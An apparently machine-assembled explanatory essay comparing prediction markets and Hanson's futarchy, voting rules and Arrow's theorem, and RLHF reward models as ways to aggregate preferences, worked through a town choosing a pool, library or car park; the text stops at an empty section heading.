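# Prediction markets, voting and learned preference models as ways of aggregating human preferences

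## Three ways to turn many preferences into one decision

Preference aggregation means combining what many people want into one choice that applies to all of them. A parliament does this when it passes a budget, and so does a company that trains a single chatbot for millions of users who disagree about what a good answer looks like. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces social choice theory, the study of such procedures, to two eighteenth-century Frenchmen, Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, who favoured rival ways of counting votes, and to the American economist Kenneth Arrow, who in 1951 asked which of all possible ways of combining rankings would meet a handful of reasonable-looking conditions. Voting remains the familiar method, but two others now have serious advocates. One uses betting prices to guide the decision, and the other trains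 one statistical model on people's judgements and then optimises against it. The three methods differ in the input they need from people.

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Observers read the price as a probability. In an example from Pew Research Center's *Trading volume on prediction markets has soared in recent months* (2026), a contract trading at 40 cents implies a 40% chance. Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026) puts combined trading on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two leading platforms, at $53 billion in July 2026. Most of the recent growth came from bets on sport, which don't decide anything for anyone. To make decisions from prices, the economist Robin Hanson proposes in *Futarchy* that people bet on national welfare with and without a policy, and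 that the policy be adopted when the prices clearly favour it. Traders stake money on what they think will happen, and their bets don't state what they would like to happen.

In a vote, a voting rule picks a winner from people's ballots. A ballot may name one option, list every option the voter finds acceptable, or rank all the options from best to worst. Voters state what they want, but usually not why or how strongly, so someone who cares deeply about the result and someone who chose at random can submit identical ballots.

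A learned preference model is trained on comparisons. Developers show many people, called labellers, pairs of outputs from an AI system and ask which output in each pair is better. They use the answers to train a reward model, which gives any output a single score, and then train the AI system to produce outputs that score well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, describe it as the main way leading AI companies make their language models more controllable. Labellers see only a tiny sample of the answers a chatbot could give, so the reward model has to estimate preferences for all the pairs nobody compared. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, argue that RLHF is a form of voting because it combines the judgements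 of people who differ into a single utility function (one score for each output, standing for everyone).

### Rankings and intensities

A small example lets us compare the methods on the same people. A town of 100 residents has a vacant site and plans for a swimming pool, a library or a car park. Sixty residents rank the pool first, the library second and the car park last. The other forty rank the library first, the car park second and the pool last. Together, these 100 rankings are the town's preference profile, the usual term for a list of every group member's preferences over the options.

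A ranking shows only the order in which a person prefers the options, not how much more they want one than another (intensity). Suppose each resident has a score for each plan, on a scale where one point stands for the same amount of welfare for everyone. At least two towns with very different scores would fit the same profile of rankings.

| | Pool | Library | Car park |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case X:** each of the sixty | 10 | 9 | 0 |
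| **Case X:** each of the forty | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| **Case X:** total for the town | 600 | 940 | 240 |
| **Case Y:** each of the sixty | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| **Case Y:** each of the forty | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| **Case Y:** total for the town | 920 | 460 | 360 |

Each resident ranks the plans in the same order in cases X and Y. In case X, the sixty would enjoy the pool only slightly more than the library, while the forty (non-swimmers, say) would get nothing from the pool, so the library produces the most welfare. In case Y, the sixty badly want somewhere to swim and have almost no use for the other plans, while the forty would be content with any plan, so the pool produces twice as much welfare as the library.

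Adding up scores is the utilitarian standard, which many people reject, but the example does not depend on it very much. Considering only the worst-off resident leads to the same two verdicts. In case X, the library leaves nobody below 9, while the pool leaves forty people at 0. In case Y, the pool leaves nobody below 8, while the library leaves sixty people at 1.

The totals depend on each resident's stake, which is the difference between the scores he or she gives two options. In the choice between pool and library, each of the sixty in case X has one point at stake, for a total of 60, and each of the forty has ten, for a total of 400. In case Y, the sixty have nine points each, for a total of 540, and the forty have two each, for a total of 80. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a general result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that, in a choice between two options, total utility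 is highest if each person's vote is weighted in proportion to his or her stake.

The damage can be larger than in the town. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) describes a group that splits evenly between options *a* and *b*. The people who prefer *a* are close to indifferent and would get about half a point from either option. The people who prefer *b* would get a full point from *b* and nothing from *a*. With 100 members, *a* yields about 25 points in total and *b* about 75, but the rankings are tied and give no reason to choose one over the other. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (2022) makes the general point that rankings give no significant information about total welfare unless the scores are restricted, for example by requiring each person's scores to add up to one, because some people may care a lot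 and others not at all.

The main reason to collect rankings is that people can supply them. Anshelevich and colleagues point out that ranking options is far easier than assigning numbers to them, and that people may not know their own numbers. Research on the problem still starts from this position. *Metric Distortion of Social Welfare Functions* (2026), for example, assumes that voters have preferences of varying intensity but that the voting rule receives only their rankings.

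AI developers have sometimes recorded how strongly people prefer one answer to another, then discarded that information. In the data for Anthropic's early Claude models, labellers marked on an eight-point scale how much better one answer was than the other. But according to the RLHF researcher Nathan Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, almost everyone trains only on which answer the labeller chose.

### Comparing one person with another

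The table assumes that a point for one resident equals a point for another. Arrow rejected such comparisons, holding that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, an essay that defends such comparisons, concedes that most economists since the 1930s have followed Lionel Robbins in believing that every mind is inscrutable to every other.

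Suppose each resident reports intensities faithfully but on a private scale, as if one person measured in inches and another in centimetres. Multiplying all of one person's scores by seven then leaves that person's preferences unchanged. But if we do this for each of the sixty in case X, the pool's total becomes 4,200 and the library's becomes 3,780 plus 400, or 4,180, so the pool now wins by 20 points. If there is no fact about whose scale is right, there is no fact about which plan is best for the town as a whole, however exactly each resident knows his or her own mind. Arrow's impossibility theorem rules out any method of combining rankings of three or more options that satisfies all his conditions. In a related result, Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the theorem still holds when the method can use intensities on private scales.

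Adding up scores doesn't require full comparability, however. If each of the forty in case Y scored every plan 8 points lower, each plan would lose 320 points and the pool would still be 460 ahead of the library. The sum requires a common unit for comparing the size of different people's gains, but nobody has to know whether one resident is happier overall than another.

One way to create a common unit is to rescale everybody's scores to the same range, with each person's worst option at 0 and best at 10. In case X the scores already span that range. In case Y the forty move from 8, 10 and 9 to 0, 10 and 5, and the pool's lead over the library shrinks from 460 points to 140. The pool still wins, but rescaling treats the forty's mild preference as a strong one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard objection that if full satisfaction counts the same for everyone, a modest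 eater happy with cheap food ranks equally with someone whom only caviar will satisfy, and it is far from obvious that this is fair.

How much of the scepticism to accept depends on what welfare is and why we want to compare it. Comparison is hard to justify if welfare is a private feeling, but outsiders can measure much of it if it consists of things such as health, income or what a person is able to do. A returning officer cannot check how strongly voters hold their preferences, and a rule that took strength into account would give everyone a reason to exaggerate. A planner who wants to know which building will do the most good can hardly avoid asking how much each person would benefit. The two cases take the planner's approach and assume a common unit for convenience, although no real town has a table like this one.

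### Values and beliefs

Here, a value is what someone wants, and a belief is what someone thinks is true or will happen. Preferences over plans nearly always contain both, because people want a plan, such as a new building, for what they expect it to bring.

Suppose that in case Y a false rumour spreads that the builder is about to go bankrupt and the pool will never open. The sixty now expect nothing from the pool, so they rank the library first, though it is worth only one point to each of them. The forty already ranked it first, so all hundred residents agree on the library, and the town gets 460 points of welfare when it could have had 920. Nobody's values have changed, but the sixty now rank the options on a false belief, and a method that faithfully combined the rankings would carry that mistake into the decision.

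People can even agree on a decision because their beliefs contradict each other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two men both prefer fighting a duel to calling it off, because each overrates his chance of winning. If they agreed on the odds, at least one of them would not want to fight. Philosophers call this spurious unanimity. It is one of the few good reasons for overriding a preference that everyone shares.

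Hanson builds his proposal on this distinction. He told the podcast Clearer Thinking that democracy aggregates both values and information, and that he would replace only the information part, which he thinks it does badly. It is unclear whether anyone can separate the two so neatly. A resident who wants a pool may say that it will keep teenagers out of trouble, which is a belief, and her explanation of why that matters may well contain another.

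Bets, ballots and comparisons record what people do, which can also differ from what they want. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a textbook chapter, describes a smart pantry that observes someone eating Doritos whenever they are on offer and infers that he prefers them. In fact, he would rather eat better but gives in to habit. Fatigue and strategy can distort choices too, so even a complete record of everyone's choices is only evidence about the preference profile.

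### Four questions for any method

Some of the information needed for a good decision is spread among the town's residents. A retired engineer may know that the site floods, and a teacher may know how many children cannot swim. One test of a method is whether it gathers such information and gives people a reason to find things out, report them honestly and keep quiet when they know nothing. Hanson starts from the complaint that governments keep adopting policies that well-informed people had good reasons to oppose beforehand.

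Knowing what tends to accompany a decision is different from knowing what the decision would cause. Suppose the council builds a pool only when its finances are sound. Residents would probably be better off in the years after a pool opened, partly because the council had money for everything else. An adviser who noticed this pattern could forecast residents' welfare quite accurately and still give bad advice about whether to build a pool.

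Every method produces a number, such as a vote count, a measure of welfare or a reward model's score, that a person or machine then tries to maximise. This number is called the optimisation target. If the town judged its plans by daily visits, a busy car park might win, although it comes last on total welfare in both cases. If the site manager's pay then depended on visits, he would find ways to raise the count that nobody had in mind when the town chose it. Lambert similarly describes the reward model as a proxy that combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and the labeller's own taste into one figure, which developers then optimise hard. It therefore matters, for each method, how long its number keeps tracking what people care about as the effort to raise it grows.

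The remaining question is whose preferences count, and how much. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this as the central welfare question about RLHF, where the labellers may be a pool of contractors who do not resemble the public, but it also arises for the town. Social choice theorists call a rule anonymous if the result stays the same when two voters swap ballots, which is the ordinary meaning of treating voters equally. Weighting votes by stake deliberately breaks anonymity. In the choice between pool and library in case X, each of the forty would count ten times as much as each of the sixty. An equal say for every person and an equal weight for every unit of welfare are both ideals of equality, and in the town they conflict. Somebody also has to decide whose preferences go into the profile. The hundred are the town's current residents, so the profile leaves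 out the family moving in next spring and the swimmers in the next village.

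## The case for letting market prices decide

Robin Hanson's plan to leave values to voters and forecasts to markets rests on three assumptions, which he sets out in *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2007). The first is that democracies fail largely because they don't bring together enough of the information people have. The second is that speculative markets, where people trade in the hope of profit, are the best general institutions known for bringing that information together. The third is that one can tell afterwards whether a nation has been rich and happy or poor and miserable.

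Hanson counts a policy as an information failure if it hurts most voters, they would have rejected it had they understood it, and someone did understand it or could have. A single voter has little reason to learn enough to understand a policy. Hanson cites surveys in which only 29% of American adults could name their congressman and only 24% could identify the First Amendment. Ignorance alone may not do much harm, since random errors cancel out in a large electorate and uninformed voters can follow informed ones. Hanson has better evidence in tariff and immigration policy, which is often closer to public opinion than to expert advice.

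Bad policies may also survive because they benefit someone powerful. Hanson accepts that democracies have other failings, but finds it hard to imagine nations adopting bad policies nearly as often if everyone knew they were bad. That is a judgement, and readers who think lobbying explains most tariffs will not share it. But if the public does ignore experts, publishing better forecasts won't help much, which is a reason to let prices determine policy rather than only inform it.

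Putting experts in charge would not solve the problem either. Hanson expects that they would look after themselves and soon stop being the people who knew most. A market is open to anyone and pays those who correct a wrong price. People who know little have a reason to stay out, and those who overrate themselves eventually lose their money. Economists recommend a policy when a statistical study suggests that it raises national income. Hanson also argues that anyone who would act on such a study should be willing to act on a market price, provided that people trade the market seriously and the price can show what a policy would cause. A persuasive study should persuade traders too, and traders who disagree with it probably have good reasons.

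### Thirty years of the proposal

In *Policy Markets*, a web page dated 25 April 1996, Hanson asked whether re-electing Bill Clinton would make war more likely. Pundits had reasons to slant their opinions, so Hanson proposed letting people bet on war, with every bet called off if Clinton lost. A second set of bets would stand only if Clinton lost. The difference between the two prices would estimate how much more or less likely war was with Clinton in office.

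Thirty years later, in *My Best Idea* (2026), Hanson described the idea as a simple combination of two old ones. Economists had long known that speculative markets gather information well, and decision theorists that information is valuable mainly when it informs a particular decision. Hanson had first wanted betting markets on the topics that fill newspapers. As a graduate student he asked where a market's information would be most valuable, and concluded that it was in estimating the consequences of each available choice.

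Hanson published an article called "Decision Markets" in 1999 and soon began to call the use of such markets in government "futarchy", as he recalls in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*. His list of *Idea Futures Publications* includes a working paper from July 2000 that considers twenty-six design issues. By 2007 the paper considered thirty-three, and the *Journal of Political Philosophy* published the final version, *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* (2013). Hanson also helped to design the Policy Analysis Market, which would have estimated trends in the Middle East under different American policies. The Pentagon cancelled it in July 2003 after critics labelled it "Terrorism Futures".

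Hanson has never claimed to have proved that futarchy would work. He thinks it is worth trying, much as an engineer would pursue a concept with a 5% chance of success if success would be worth thirty times the cost of trying. In 2026 he reports that organisations have been reluctant to run trials because their decisions are usually political, but that some have begun in the last few years. He still has very high expectations, because he thinks a government that reliably achieved any feasible goal would change almost everything.

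### How a decision market works

Suppose the town's council has provisionally chosen the library for its vacant site, and a resident proposes the pool instead. The council first adopts a welfare measure, the number that will determine how bets pay out. Two years after the building opens, an independent agency will ask all hundred residents to rate their satisfaction with it from 0 to 10, and publish the average.

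An exchange then opens two markets for a contract that pays one dollar for each point of average satisfaction. Trades in the first market stand only if the town builds the pool, and trades in the second stand only if it builds the library. These are conditional contracts, and together they form a decision market.

A trader who expects the pool to produce an average satisfaction of 6 will buy a pool contract priced at $5. If the town builds the pool, a survey average of 6 earns her a dollar and an average of 4 loses her a dollar. If the town builds the library, the exchange cancels the trade and returns her $5, so she can concentrate on how residents would feel about a pool. People who think the price is too high sell, and trading continues until nobody wants to move the price further. The final price serves as the traders' joint estimate of average satisfaction if the town builds the pool.

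When trading closes, the council compares the two prices and replaces the library with the pool if the pool's price is clearly higher. Hanson suggests a cautious test for "clearly higher": a gap at least twice the spread between buying and selling offers, averaged over each of two consecutive weeks. He would also charge $100,000 to make a national proposal and return ten times the fee if the proposal passed. If nobody trades, the status quo stands. The council should decide shortly after trading closes, at an announced time, because information that arrives between the price and the decision can distort the price (decision selection bias).

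Once the town chooses the pool, the exchange refunds everyone who traded in the library market. Contracts in the pool market pay out two years later, after the survey.

An exchange can avoid the paperwork of cancelling trades. A bank can issue a pair of assets for $1, one that pays $1 if Clinton wins and another that pays $1 if he doesn't. The bank takes no risk because exactly one of them will pay. People can then trade an asset that pays $1 if Clinton wins and war follows for a fraction of the asset that pays $1 if he wins. If the Clinton-and-war asset is worth 10 cents and the Clinton asset is worth 50 cents, the implied chance of war if Clinton wins is 20%.

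### A program that always trades

A town of 100 people may have too few traders, so someone who wants to buy pool contracts on Tuesday may not find a seller that day. Chen and Pennock (2012) point out in *A Utility Framework for Bounded-Loss Market Makers* that posting an offer in a thin market also gives away information with little chance of gain, so people wait for others to post first.

The usual remedy is an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price and takes the other side of any trade, with a sponsor to cover its losses. *The Possibilities and Limitations of Private Prediction Markets* (2016) describes Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule as the most common market maker of its type, and *LOPMM* (2026) still builds on it. The program counts the contracts that traders hold on each of *N* possible outcomes (q₁, q₂ and so on) and puts the counts into a cost function:

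C = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + … + e^(q_N/b))

A trader pays C after the trade minus C before it. The price of a contract on outcome 1 is e^(q₁/b) divided by the sum inside the brackets, so the prices of all outcomes add up to $1. The sponsor chooses *b*, which controls how quickly prices move.

Suppose the council wants a forecast of whether at least half the residents would use the pool in its first year, and sets *b* at 100. Both outcomes start at 50 cents. A trader who buys 50 "yes" contracts raises C from 69.3 to 97.4, so she pays about $28, or 56 cents each, and the "yes" price rises to 62 cents. To maximize her expected profit, she would keep buying until the price equals her estimate of the probability.

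If all *N* outcomes start at the same price, the sponsor can lose at most *b* × ln *N*. Here that is 100 × ln 2, or about $69, however many people trade. With ten outcomes it would be about $230. The loss is limited because each trader in effect takes over the previous trader's position, so the sponsor pays only for the difference between the opening forecast and the last one. If *b* were 200, the same purchase would move the price only to 56 cents, but the sponsor could lose $139. Chen and Pennock treat this loss as the cost of gathering information. In a decision market, the council bears it only for the plan it builds, because the exchange cancels the other trades.

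The logarithmic rule also suits conditional bets. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, proves that a bet on one event, conditional on a second, doesn't change the quoted probability of the second. For example, a trader can bet that residents will use the pool if the town builds it, and the quoted chance that the town will build it stays the same.

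### What a price averages

Traders may disagree about an event and may have very different amounts to bet. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, consider traders who try to make their wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets. This amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. If these traders take the price as given and don't revise their beliefs when they see it, buying and selling balance at

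p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_n p_n

where each *w* is a trader's share of the total wealth and the matching *p* is the probability that he or she gives the event. The price is therefore the average belief, weighted by wealth.

For example, one trader has $900 and believes an event has a 0.3 chance of happening, and another has $100 and believes the chance is 0.8. The price is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 0.35, while the plain average of their beliefs is 0.55. At 35 cents, the poorer trader stakes about $69 and buys 198 contracts, and the richer trader takes the other side, risking about $129. With equal wealth, as in *Condorcet Markets* (2023), the price would be the plain average.

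The argument for such an unequal average is that the weights change after each bet. If the event happens, the poorer trader ends with $229 and the richer with $771. If each then gives a second event the same probability they gave the first, its price will be 0.41. If the first event doesn't happen, the poorer trader has $31. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that wealth moves between traders exactly as Bayes' rule would revise the probability that each of them is right. They measure error by log loss, a penalty that grows as the probability given to the actual outcome shrinks. Over any number of bets, the market's total log loss exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where *w* is that trader's starting share of wealth. For a trader who began with a tenth of the money, the limit is 2.3.

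A town that chooses a building once a decade gives its traders few chances to win influence in this way. Other kinds of trader produce other averages of beliefs, though none of these averages includes anyone's wishes. When traders care only about expected profit and bet up to a fixed budget, the price can lie far from the mean belief. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) responded to the economist Charles Manski's complaint that little theory supported reading prices as probabilities, and set out conditions under which prices match mean beliefs.

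### The town under different measures

Suppose the council opens a market for each of the three plans, traders forecast accurately, and residents answer the survey with their scores from cases X and Y. The prices then depend on which measure the council adopted. For the last row, suppose the pool would bring in $40,000 a year in fees, the library nothing and the car park $90,000.

| Measure | Pool | Library | Car park | Plan chosen |
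|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average satisfaction, case X | 6.0 | 9.4 | 2.4 | Library |
| Average satisfaction, case Y | 9.2 | 4.6 | 3.6 | Pool |
| Share of residents who get their first choice, either case | 60% | 40% | 0% | Pool |
| Yearly revenue from the site, either case | $40,000 | $0 | $90,000 | Car park |

If the measure is average satisfaction, the town builds the plan with the highest total welfare in both cases, which no method that uses only rankings could do. But the information about how strongly residents feel comes from the survey, not the betting. A keen swimmer in case X can make money by buying underpriced library contracts if she expects the library to please more people, and so can someone who has never visited the town. Averaging the survey scores also requires assuming that a point for one resident equals a point for another.

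The third measure counts only first choices, so the pool wins in both cases, including the one where it leaves forty residents with nothing. If the town uses revenue as the measure, the traders' forecasts are just as accurate, but they lead the town to choose the car park, its worst plan for total welfare. A decision market forecasts how each plan will score on a measure, and whoever chooses the measure has to supply the values.

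The market does have an advantage when people are misinformed. In case Y, all hundred residents ranked the library first after a false rumour about the builder's bankruptcy. A bookkeeper at the firm who knew better could hardly have changed the result with one ballot. In a market, she could buy pool contracts. Suppose the rumour has pushed their price down to $2 while library contracts sell for $4.60. If she and people who wonder what she knows buy enough to lift the pool's price clearly above the library's, the town builds the pool and her contracts pay $9.20 each. If she runs out of money when the price reaches $4, the town builds the library and she gets only a refund. Hanson concedes that people gain little by supporting proposals that are unlikely to pass. He suggests trying such proposals on a small scale first, or using the same insight to bet on proposals that do pass.

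### Choosing the measure

Hanson's slides *Conditional Markets* list war deaths, share prices, GDP per head and unemployment among the outcomes that a market could estimate. For a nation, he proposes starting with GDP, the value of everything a country produces, and improving on it. His simplest version takes the square root of each year's GDP and averages the results over future years, discounting them by a few per cent a year. A refinement adds up the square roots of separate groups' GDP, which favours a more equal division. If two groups produce 100 and 4, the roots add up to 12, but if they produce 64 and 36, the roots add up to 14 even though total output is lower.

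Representatives could include lifespan, leisure, happiness and the environment in the measure of welfare, and subtract for rights violations. They could also give some weight to foreigners and animals. Hanson suggests a weight of 10% for any person anywhere, and 50% for allies, possible children and likely migrants. Traders have no special knowledge of whether 10% is right.

One swimming pool would barely change a national measure, so Hanson proposes that markets approve general rules that rely on narrower measures. For example, markets might approve a rule to build any stadium that traders expect to raise regional welfare, or any stadium that they expect to make a profit. As with the town's satisfaction and revenue, these measures could favour different projects.

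A survey comes closer to measuring what residents feel, and it can record how strongly they feel it. But residents who know what their answers will decide have a reason to distort them, and people try to game any measure that controls decisions.

A company can largely avoid these difficulties by using its share price, because shareholders mostly agree that they want it to be higher and the stock market already measures it every day. In Hanson's example, traders buy and sell a company's shares in two conditional markets, one for dismissing the chief executive by the end of the quarter and one for keeping him. If the dismissal price stays clearly higher, the board must dismiss him. A junior employee who knows how badly he runs the company can trade anonymously and profit from the improvement. Organisations that issue tradable digital tokens can use the token price in the same way. Both prices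 reflect what staff, customers or neighbours want only so far as it affects the value of the shares or tokens.

Hanson offers another measure in *What Is Liberal Futarchy?*, for places whose people pursue different ends. It adds up the market price of everything residents could sell if they left. When people can't pursue their aims in a place, they go elsewhere and stop bidding for its houses and land, so the total falls. Unlike a GDP forecast, these prices reflect preferences, because they depend on what people are willing to pay.

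Willingness to pay also depends on how much money people have. Suppose that in case X each of the sixty would pay $100 for a point of welfare, and each of the forty, who are poorer, would pay $10. Together the sixty would pay $6,000 to have the pool instead of the library, and the forty would pay $4,000 to have the library instead. A measure based on these totals would favour the pool, although the forty have 400 points at stake and the sixty only 60.

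Hanson worries instead that market prices discount future returns so heavily that later generations soon count for almost nothing. He would prefer to put much of the weight on a distant goal, such as medical immortality or a million people living in space, and the rest on asset prices. Few electorates would choose either goal, which shows that people can accept the method and still disagree widely about values.

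### Can values and beliefs be separated?

The economist Tyler Cowen has said he would bet against futarchy because he doubts that values and beliefs can be separated so easily. The example of the town partly supports his objection. Residents may not know how much they value quiet until they have lived beside a busy pool. Some may oppose charging children to swim whatever the consequences, so they object to the policy itself rather than its outcome. Anyone deciding how much weight to give health or income in a welfare measure also needs beliefs about what makes lives go well.

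Hanson's best reply is that nobody has to write down a complete set of values in advance. Representatives could start with GDP and consider one amendment at a time. Supporters would cite real or hypothetical choices where the amended measure gives a better answer, opponents would cite choices where it gives a worse one, and representatives would decide which errors to tolerate. The measure can also count actions as good or bad in themselves, so a council could include a penalty for charging children.

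Hanson proposes a second market to handle values that change. It would estimate welfare under the definition in force a year later, and it could veto a proposal that looks good only under today's definition. Traders could stop the pool if they expected residents to discover that they cared about noise and representatives to add it to the measure within the year. In *Response to Suri Re Futarchy*, Hanson adds that many objections to futarchy apply to any system for making major policy choices. A legislature must also trade health against income, usually without stating how much of one it would give up for the other.

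These answers show that a measure can work without a perfect separation, but each has a drawback. The veto helps only if traders can foresee the change of mind and representatives act on it in time. If a measure may count actions, a majority that wants a certain road can give a large bonus to any future in which the road exists, and traders will then have to approve the road. Hanson would have courts strike down such definitions, and says that at worst the system would revert to something like familiar democracy.

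Values and beliefs are also easier to separate on some subjects than on others. Hanson suggests central banking as an early use in government because specialists largely agree on the outcomes they want, such as growth with low inflation and unemployment, and disagree mostly about how to get them. People would still disagree about what to want, and in *Futarchy Futurism* Hanson expects arguments about values to gain status as arguments about facts lose it.

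## The case for voting

Somebody has to choose a welfare measure before a decision market can open, and Hanson leaves that choice to voters and their representatives. A town could instead vote on the plans themselves. Residents would then not need an agreed definition of welfare, a survey two years later or a common scale for comparing a swimmer's pleasure with a reader's. Someone who objects to charging children for swimming can vote against the pool for that reason alone, without anyone having to work out how many points the objection is worth.

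Voting also gives people equal standing, because a ballot counts the same whoever casts it, whereas a market price gives more weight to traders with more money. In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) argue for replacing majority rule, but they grant that it treats people fairly by giving everyone an equal chance to influence the outcome. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, when there are only two options, majority rule is the only rule that ignores who cast which ballot, favours neither option in advance, never counts a vote against the option it supports, and lets a single change of mind break a tie.

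The losers have to live with the result, so they need a reason to accept it. Each of the forty who didn't want a pool had as much say as each of the sixty who did. The forty can also watch the count, and next time they may be in the majority. Conitzer and colleagues expect people to accept an AI system more readily if its developers use sound voting methods to combine a wide range of views. The argument is weaker if the same forty people lose every vote. Posner and Weyl call this the tyranny of the majority, and list remedies that societies have tried, including supermajority rules and rights that courts protect.

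### What a majority knows

Voting can combine people's beliefs as well as their preferences. Suppose all the residents want a pool only if the ground can support one, and they vote on whether it can. Each voter has a 60% chance of being right, and the voters' errors are independent. With three voters, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

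Condorcet published the general result, now known as his jury theorem, in 1785. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (Strnad, 2025) sets out its two parts. If voters judge independently and all have the same better-than-even chance of being right, a larger electorate is more reliable, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as it grows. A large enough group of voters who are each right slightly more than half the time will therefore outperform any panel of fallible experts.

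The theorem also implies that adding voters makes the majority less reliable when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each of 101 voters has a 40% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2% of the time. Independence matters just as much. If all 101 voters take their opinion from one local newspaper that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time. The false rumour about the builder's bankruptcy had this effect, since a hundred residents repeated the same mistake. Strnad points out that discussion before a vote can help or harm. If it spreads everyone's evidence, each voter can make the best available judgement, but if it spreads only one striking claim, that claim drowns out the other evidence.

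Voters also differ in how much they know. Suppose one engineer has a 90% chance of judging the ground correctly and two neighbours have a 60% chance each. A majority vote among the three is right 79% of the time, so the group would decide better if the neighbours abstained and left the decision to the engineer. Strnad finds that abstention, including using only some of one's votes, works well when voters know how good their information is. Unlike a market, an election gives the neighbours no financial reason to stay out, so it depends on them to recognise that they know less and abstain.

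The theorem applies only to questions with a right answer and to voters who all want to find it. Few votes on public buildings meet those conditions. A non-swimmer who knows that the ground is sound may still vote for the library, and no one can tell from his ballot whether he was expressing a belief or a preference.

### One profile, two winners

With three or more options, the town needs a rule for turning ballots into a winner. Under plurality, each resident names one plan and the plan with the most votes wins. The pool gets 60 votes, the library 40 and the car park none.

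Condorcet preferred to compare the options two at a time. The pool beats both the library and the car park by 60 to 40, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote.

Borda's method gives an option one point for each option below it on each ballot. With three plans, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a last place none. The pool gets two points from each of the sixty and none from the forty, for a total of 120. The library gets one point from each of the sixty and two from each of the forty, for a total of 140, so the library wins. Stanford's textbook chapter connects the Borda count to a common way of training chatbots on people's comparisons.

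| Rule | Pool | Library | Car park | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 60 | 40 | 0 | Pool |
| Borda count | 120 | 140 | 40 | Library |
| Borda count without the car park | 60 | 40 | – | Pool |
| Borda count when 21 of the sixty rank the library last | 120 | 119 | 61 | Pool |

Every resident prefers the library to the car park, so the car park cannot win. Yet if the council removes it from the ballot, the Borda winner changes from the library to the pool. The library's supporters could therefore make the library win by proposing the car park.

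The library can also lose its lead with all three plans still on the ballot. Suppose 21 of the sixty come to like the car park more than the library. Everyone still ranks the pool and the library in the same order as before, but the library loses 21 points and the pool wins 120 to 119.

Head-to-head voting avoids this problem because it compares the pool and the library without considering the car park. But it can fail to produce a winner at all. Suppose three people rank the plans as follows:

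- pool, library, car park
- library, car park, pool
- car park, pool, library

Among three voters, the pool beats the library, the library beats the car park, and the car park beats the pool, each by two votes to one. Whichever plan they choose, two of them would prefer another. Condorcet discovered this cycle, known as the paradox of voting.

### Arrow's theorem

Before Arrow, scholars had mostly studied one voting rule at a time. Arrow started from the properties that a good rule should have and asked which rules have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions for a rule that turns individual rankings into a group ranking:

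- The rule must work for every possible preference profile.
- It must always produce a ranking of the options, possibly with ties but never with a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking must do so too.
- There must be no dictator, meaning a person whose every preference automatically becomes the group's.
- The group's ranking of two options must depend only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).

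Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. The Borda count violates the last condition, as the example of the 21 residents showed, and head-to-head voting violates the second.

A standard proof shows that any rule that meets the other four conditions must have a dictator. A group of residents is decisive if the town's ranking agrees with them whenever they all prefer one option to another, whatever everyone else thinks. The whole town is decisive, because the rule must respect unanimous preferences. The proof works by showing that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller one.

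Take a decisive group and divide it into northerners and southerners. Let the northerners have the first ranking in Condorcet's cycle, the southerners the second, and everyone else in town the third. The northerners and southerners all prefer the library to the car park, so the town must rank the library above the car park. It must also rank the pool and the car park somehow:

- If the pool is above the car park, the northerners have prevailed against everyone else, because only they prefer the pool to the car park.
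- If the pool isn't above the car park, it must be below the library, because the library is above the car park. The southerners have then prevailed against everyone else, because only they prefer the library to the pool.

Either way, a smaller group has prevailed alone on one pair of options, and it must then prevail on every pair. To see why, suppose the group was the northerners, who prevailed on the pool over the car park. Consider a new profile in which they rank the pool first, the car park second and the library last, while everyone else ranks the car park first and the other two in any order. The town ranks the pool above the car park, because the northerners prevail on that pair, and the car park above the library, because everyone agrees on that. It must therefore rank the pool above the library. By independence, this result can depend only on how people rank the pool and the library,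 and people outside the north may rank those two in either order. The northerners therefore prevail on that pair whatever the others think. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, so the northerners are decisive. Dividing them in two and repeating the argument eventually leaves a decisive group with one member, who is a dictator.

A vote can be a fair way to settle a disagreement even if the group has no single will to discover. The political scientist William Riker therefore went too far when he took the theorem to show that government by the will of the people is an incoherent illusion. But the theorem does undermine the claim that a particular winner is simply what the people want. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and options A, B and C. The Borda count chooses C. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and transfers its ballots,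 chooses A. Ranked pairs, which in this example breaks a cycle by ignoring the narrowest majority, chooses B. All three rules have serious defenders, so whoever selects the rule helps decide the outcome.

### Ways around the theorem

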